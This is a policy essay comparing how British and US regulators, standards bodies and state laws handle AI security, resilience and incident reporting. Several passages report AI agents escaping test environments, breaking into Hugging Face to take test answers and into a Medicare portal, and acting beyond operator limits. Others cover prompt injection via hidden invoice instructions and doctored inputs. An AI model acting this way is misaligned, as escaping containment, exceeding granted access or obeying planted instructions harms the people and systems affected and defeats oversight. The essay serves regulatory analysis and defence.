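In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that regulators should also treat AI as a matter of operational resilience, which means keeping important services going when something fails. British financial regulators already require banks to identify their important services, list what each depends on and set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption they could accept. Banks must then show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions.

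These rules already apply to AI, but Shelby thinks many banks assess a model's fairness and accuracy without asking what would happen if it were unavailable. An accurate, fair and well-documented model can still be the only one the bank can use. Shelby proposes that banks rank each AI dependency by how critical it is and how easily they could replace it, and that they prepare a fallback.

Shelby's best argument is that a model can keep running while its answers get worse, which he calls silent degradation. A bank might decide that it can tolerate one day without loan decisions. In the lending experiment, doctored forms made one model miss far more bad loans, but it still answered every request, so the bank would have recorded no disruption. Shelby wants the bank to decide in advance how inaccurate the scores can become before the service counts as failed.

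This would be an improvement, though it is harder to measure than an outage. The bank may not know for months which borrowers will default. It can instead watch for changes in the applications. That would reveal a new type of customer fairly quickly but might miss a fraudster whose figures look ordinary.

Resilience supervision could also reach developers that a single bank can't influence. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified the risk that if many banks depend on the same model, one failure could affect them all. The Treasury can designate companies as "critical third parties" if their failure would threaten the financial system, and they then come under the financial regulators' rules. Shelby expects major AI and cloud providers to be designated.

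The approach would miss harm that a working service causes. A scoring model that turns down people from certain districts can run for years within its impact tolerance, and Shelby accepts that resilience rules can't replace fairness rules. Resilience rules also protect a service's own users better than they protect outsiders. OpenAI, for example, could have kept all its products running while its agents were inside Hugging Face.

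A second supplier may not help against an attack either. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so a bank that switched models during an attack might still be vulnerable. Its fallback should include loan officers who can still assess an application by hand.

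## The United States' division of the work among agencies and states

Like Britain, the United States has no general AI regulator. Its federal agencies write standards, test models and give advice, but they mostly lack the power to make private companies comply. Binding rules come from the regulators of particular industries and from a few states with laws for the largest AI developers.

### What the federal agencies do

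| Agency | Work on AI | Power over private companies |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Writes standards and guidance | None; its security controls bind federal agencies |
| NIST's AI centre | Tests models | None; developers take part by agreement |
| CISA | Advises on cyber defence and helps coordinate responses to attacks | Very little; it can give orders to civilian federal agencies |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Acts against deceptive or unfair business practices | Can investigate and sue, but not banks |

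NIST's centre was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It changed its name when the government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that some experts call more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). Recent federal documents therefore use "SI" where other governments write "AI".

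The White House has also arranged a security review of the most capable models before their release. According to the AI Now Institute, only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, will see the review's framework. There is good reason to keep test questions secret, but if the framework is secret too, a bank that buys a reviewed model can't tell what the reviewers looked for.

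CISA's role may expand beyond advising. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the agency within 72 hours, but this duty does not begin until CISA's detailed rule takes effect.

The FTC has already dealt with a harmful model that nobody had attacked. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves, more often in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. The case required only a practice that harmed consumers in a way they couldn't reasonably avoid, not an attack. But the FTC usually acts after the harm, and it has no legal authority over the bank's scoring model.

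### One old control, applied to a hiring program

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has long set out how federal agencies should protect their computers. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. In an outline for a workshop in January, NIST (2026) proposed four overlays for AI, covering predictive models, generative models, agents and the work of developers. One of its two examples for predictive models is a program, much like the bank's, that screens CVs and learns from later interviews and hires.

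Control CM-04, Impact Analyses, requires an organisation to work out how a change will affect security and privacy before making it. Suppose the bank wants to retrain its hiring program on last year's hires. Under the ordinary control, an engineer would ask whether the new version changes who can read the CVs or depends on a library with a known flaw. If the answers were satisfactory, the update could go ahead.

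NIST's outline extends the analysis to the data pipeline and the model's behaviour, because even a minor change of configuration could introduce bias or reduce accuracy. It does not prescribe particular tests, but the bank would probably have to add these steps:

1. Check where the new training records came from and who could have altered them.

2. Run the old and new versions on the same CVs and see which applicants move on or off the shortlist.

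3. Compare those movements for men and women, and look for an explanation if they differ.

4. Try doctored CVs on both versions, in case the new one is easier to fool.

The third step would catch an update that cut the number of women on the shortlist from 180 to 140 while leaving the number of men at 200. Security controls don't usually lead engineers to make that comparison. But the outline gives no guidance on how large a difference is acceptable, so someone else has to decide whether the bank may use the new version.

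The outline works through 11 controls in this way. NIST did not change the wording of any requirement. For one control it suggested when to scan for vulnerabilities, and otherwise it only added explanation. Five of the 11 are already in the standard set for systems where a breach would do moderate damage. This is good evidence that security agencies already have much of the framework they need. It also means that the organisation still has to make the hard judgements. For example, under the control on quality metrics, a model should not go into use until it meets metrics that the organisation chooses.

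For predictive models, NIST advises checking incoming data for system commands, much as software checks for SQL injection. That makes sense for a form with fixed fields, but it would not stop prompt injection in chatbots, so the overlay for generative AI will need a different defense.

NIST planned to publish drafts of the general volume and the first overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. In late May, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), still listed only the existing taxonomy of attacks. NIST has since issued a draft successor to that taxonomy, but it does not appear to have published a draft of any overlay by early December.

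### The cybersecurity profile

While the overlays are for engineers who configure systems, NIST's other project is for the people who decide what a security programme should cover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds AI to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a list of results an organisation should achieve, such as knowing what equipment it has and detecting intruders.

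NIST divides the profile into three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The bank would need the first for its chatbot. It would need the second if it used a language model to sort security alerts, as Hugging Face does. It would need the third even if it used no AI, because criminals could send its staff convincing messages written by a model.

NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January. It held three working sessions in April and May 2026, and in mid-November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile will be voluntary, though KPMG (2026), a consultancy, expects that regulators may use it as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care. A company that ignored it could then have trouble defending itself after a breach.

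### Where the binding rules come from

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that looks for tumours in scans. Since 2023, manufacturers seeking approval for a device that can connect to the internet have had to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, show that they can supply security updates, and list the device's software components. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has a cybersecurity rule for the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. California and New York also have laws for developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. These laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

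| Rule | Security duty | Who receives incident reports, and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Vulnerability plan, updates and component list | FDA, normally within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could | Refusal of approval; fines of up to $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before inflation adjustments |
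| New York DFS cybersecurity rule | Security programme based on a risk assessment, with access controls, testing and oversight of suppliers | DFS, within 72 hours of determining that a reportable incident has occurred; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Depends on the licence; DFS often negotiates a settlement |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Publish and follow a framework that includes protection of unreleased weights | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation |
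| New York's frontier AI law (RAISE Act), from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | A new office within DFS, within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The FDA's reporting rule covers harm of unknown cause better than any of the EU's cybersecurity laws. If the scanning software misses a tumour and the patient is seriously harmed, the manufacturer has to report it without first establishing whether an intruder altered the weights or the model learned badly. However, a doctor who trusts a clear scan may not discover the mistake for a year.

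The FDA also handles retraining sensibly. It can approve a plan in advance that sets out which changes the manufacturer may make to a model and how the manufacturer will test each one. The manufacturer can then update the model within those limits without a new application. A banking supervisor could do the same for credit-scoring models.

DFS told firms in October 2024 how its existing rule applies to AI, without adding requirements. The rule covers incidents at suppliers, so a New York bank whose scoring model arrived with altered weights would probably have to report the attack once it threatened material harm to the business. The biased scoring model would not have to be reported under this rule, because it involves no attack. DFS has separate guidance on discrimination by insurers' models, so the same regulator deals with both problems under different rules.

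New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) can penalize companies for ordinary mistakes. PayPal paid $2 million in January 2025 after changes to its systems exposed customers' social security numbers. DFS found that PayPal had not properly trained the team responsible for the changes. Under existing law, DFS could bring a similar case against a bank that let untrained staff fine-tune its chatbot.

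### How much the frontier laws add

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says California, New York and Illinois built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The risk of a penalty gives the framework some force, but also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less in it.

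In California, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, although a security specialist would count the theft itself as an incident. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company might not have to tell the state until somebody got hurt.

California's choice of the Office of Emergency Services to receive reports makes some sense because the office, which deals with earthquakes and wildfires, also houses the state's cybersecurity centre. The office may accept compliance with federal rules or guidance in place of the state's reporting duty if the federal reporting standards are at least as strict. This is a form of deemed compliance, but the federal government would first have to produce a suitable standard.

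The law also partly covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover internal use as well as public releases, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face are a good example of why. But a summary would help only if the developer had foreseen the risk. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying the law to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

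### Attempts to replace the state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

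A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would override some state AI laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The ban would probably cover the frontier AI laws of California and New York but not the DFS cybersecurity rule, because that rule regulates banks and insurers regardless of what software they use.

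Other proposals differ on who could stop a dangerous model. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A draft by Anthropic, leaked in October, would in effect leave that power with the Commerce Department alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The choice is partly between a security department and Commerce, whose AI specialists at NIST write standards and test models.

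Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Such a high threshold may be reasonable for a complete ban, but the theft of test answers from Hugging Face would have fallen far below it. Regulators would still need a milder power, such as ordering a developer to disconnect its test environment.

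The bills also differ on lawsuits. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Some senators instead want to limit both the liability of large technology firms and the states' power to enforce the law against them, a plan that EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* opposes. If Congress adopted that plan without a strong federal regulator, the state attorneys general, who were among the first to demand records from OpenAI, would lose much of their leverage. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026.

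### Would ordinary security have been enough?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants new rules to start from established cybersecurity practice. In September, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues urged lawmakers to focus on risks demonstrated by the recent incidents, and to close gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with other people's security. In November, McKinney and Python (2026) argued in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that the breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal likely would not have happened if the companies had followed basic security protocols, and that poor monitoring delayed discovery of most incidents.

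The argument is strong in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had relied on an environment that its models could escape. It is weaker in the Medicare portal case, because that agent needed the internet to do its research. Better isolation would have stopped the research as well as the break-in, so OpenAI would have had to rely on live monitoring instead.

Federal agencies have since applied established security practice to cases where the possible intruder is the company's own agent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, which include giving agents only the access they need, restricting network connections to an approved list, watching for attempts to copy the model's weights and being able to shut an agent down quickly. It also advises developers to assume that agents will frequently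 find and exploit weaknesses. Most of this would be familiar to security engineers, and the document links many of its items to NIST's existing framework.

It also defines a new kind of event, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The agencies describe these and cybersecurity incidents as "not coextensive". If the bank's payment agent sends money to the wrong company on its own initiative, that could be a control incident even if no computer was breached. If the agent did so because an invoice contained hidden instructions, the document would treat the action as instructed and the attack as the primary cause. The bank may not know which happened when it has to start responding. It helps that the document also covers near misses and advises notifying the government, but no company has to follow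 it.

The best reply to EFF is that none of these measures changes what the model has learned to do. Suppose a developer runs a billion agent tasks, and the agent tries to break into something in one task per million, or 1,000 times. If the developer's security stops 99% of those attempts, ten succeed. Stopping 99.9% would reduce that to one, and so would training that made the agent try a tenth as often. But a customer who installs the model gets the benefit of the training without the developer's isolated servers and monitoring staff. A small company with weak security would be running the same model with far less protection from its mistakes.

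OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes a similar position. It lists alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), monitoring, security and incident response as lessons from the breaches. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the incidents as more than a failure of its own precautions. Still, it agrees with EFF on a good deal, since it wants governments to require developers, and the companies and people who use their models, to secure the systems they control.

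EFF has the better case on what the law should require first. An inspector can already check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, but there is no comparably reliable way to check how often a model will try to escape. NIST (2026) also cites the proof that some prompt can always defeat a model's defences as a reason for continuous monitoring and updating, so security measures would still be necessary even with better training. However, a law that required only security measures would give a developer little reason to fix a model that kept trying to escape, as long as the attempts failed.

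### What specialists gain and what nobody covers

The American arrangement leaves some decisions to agencies that know the field. The FDA can weigh a missed tumour against a false alarm, and DFS knows what a week without loan decisions would do to a bank. Neither needs to become an AI regulator to ask sensible questions about a model in its own field. States and cities can also act before Congress agrees on a law. New York City requires employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited for bias every year, which is more outside scrutiny than the EU's AI Act requires for the same use.

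If the bank's program shortlisted 14% of women and 20% of men, the audit would report a ratio of 0.70. US employment regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The city sets no minimum ratio, so the bank could publish the result and keep using the program unless someone brought a discrimination case. An employer outside the city might never have to calculate the ratio.

Coverage is worst for systems outside regulated industries. DFS can inspect a bank that uses a language model, but it can inspect the model's developer only if the developer holds a DFS licence. The new office for frontier developers will start collecting reports in 2027, but only on the narrow list of incidents that the law defines. If a smaller developer's agent breaks into a hospital, the developer may fall below the revenue and computing thresholds, in which case only the hospital would report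 the breach, under health privacy rules.

More voluntary guidance will not fill that gap, though it could make a later law easier to write. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulation of AI and Cybersecurity* includes a practical suggestion from Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which helps organisations find security flaws. Cohen wants the channels through which outsiders report such flaws to accept reports of AI vulnerabilities and "unintended outcomes" too. HackerOne would gain business from this, but a rejected job applicant or a puzzled doctor would also have somewhere to report a problem.

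The recipient would still need to know which agency should act. After a workshop with more than 400 participants in May, NIST listed clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the work still to do (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). Agencies' roles also need to be clearer, because a report of a break-in by an AI agent could currently go to CISA, the FBI, the FTC or a state office, and none of them would have to examine the model.
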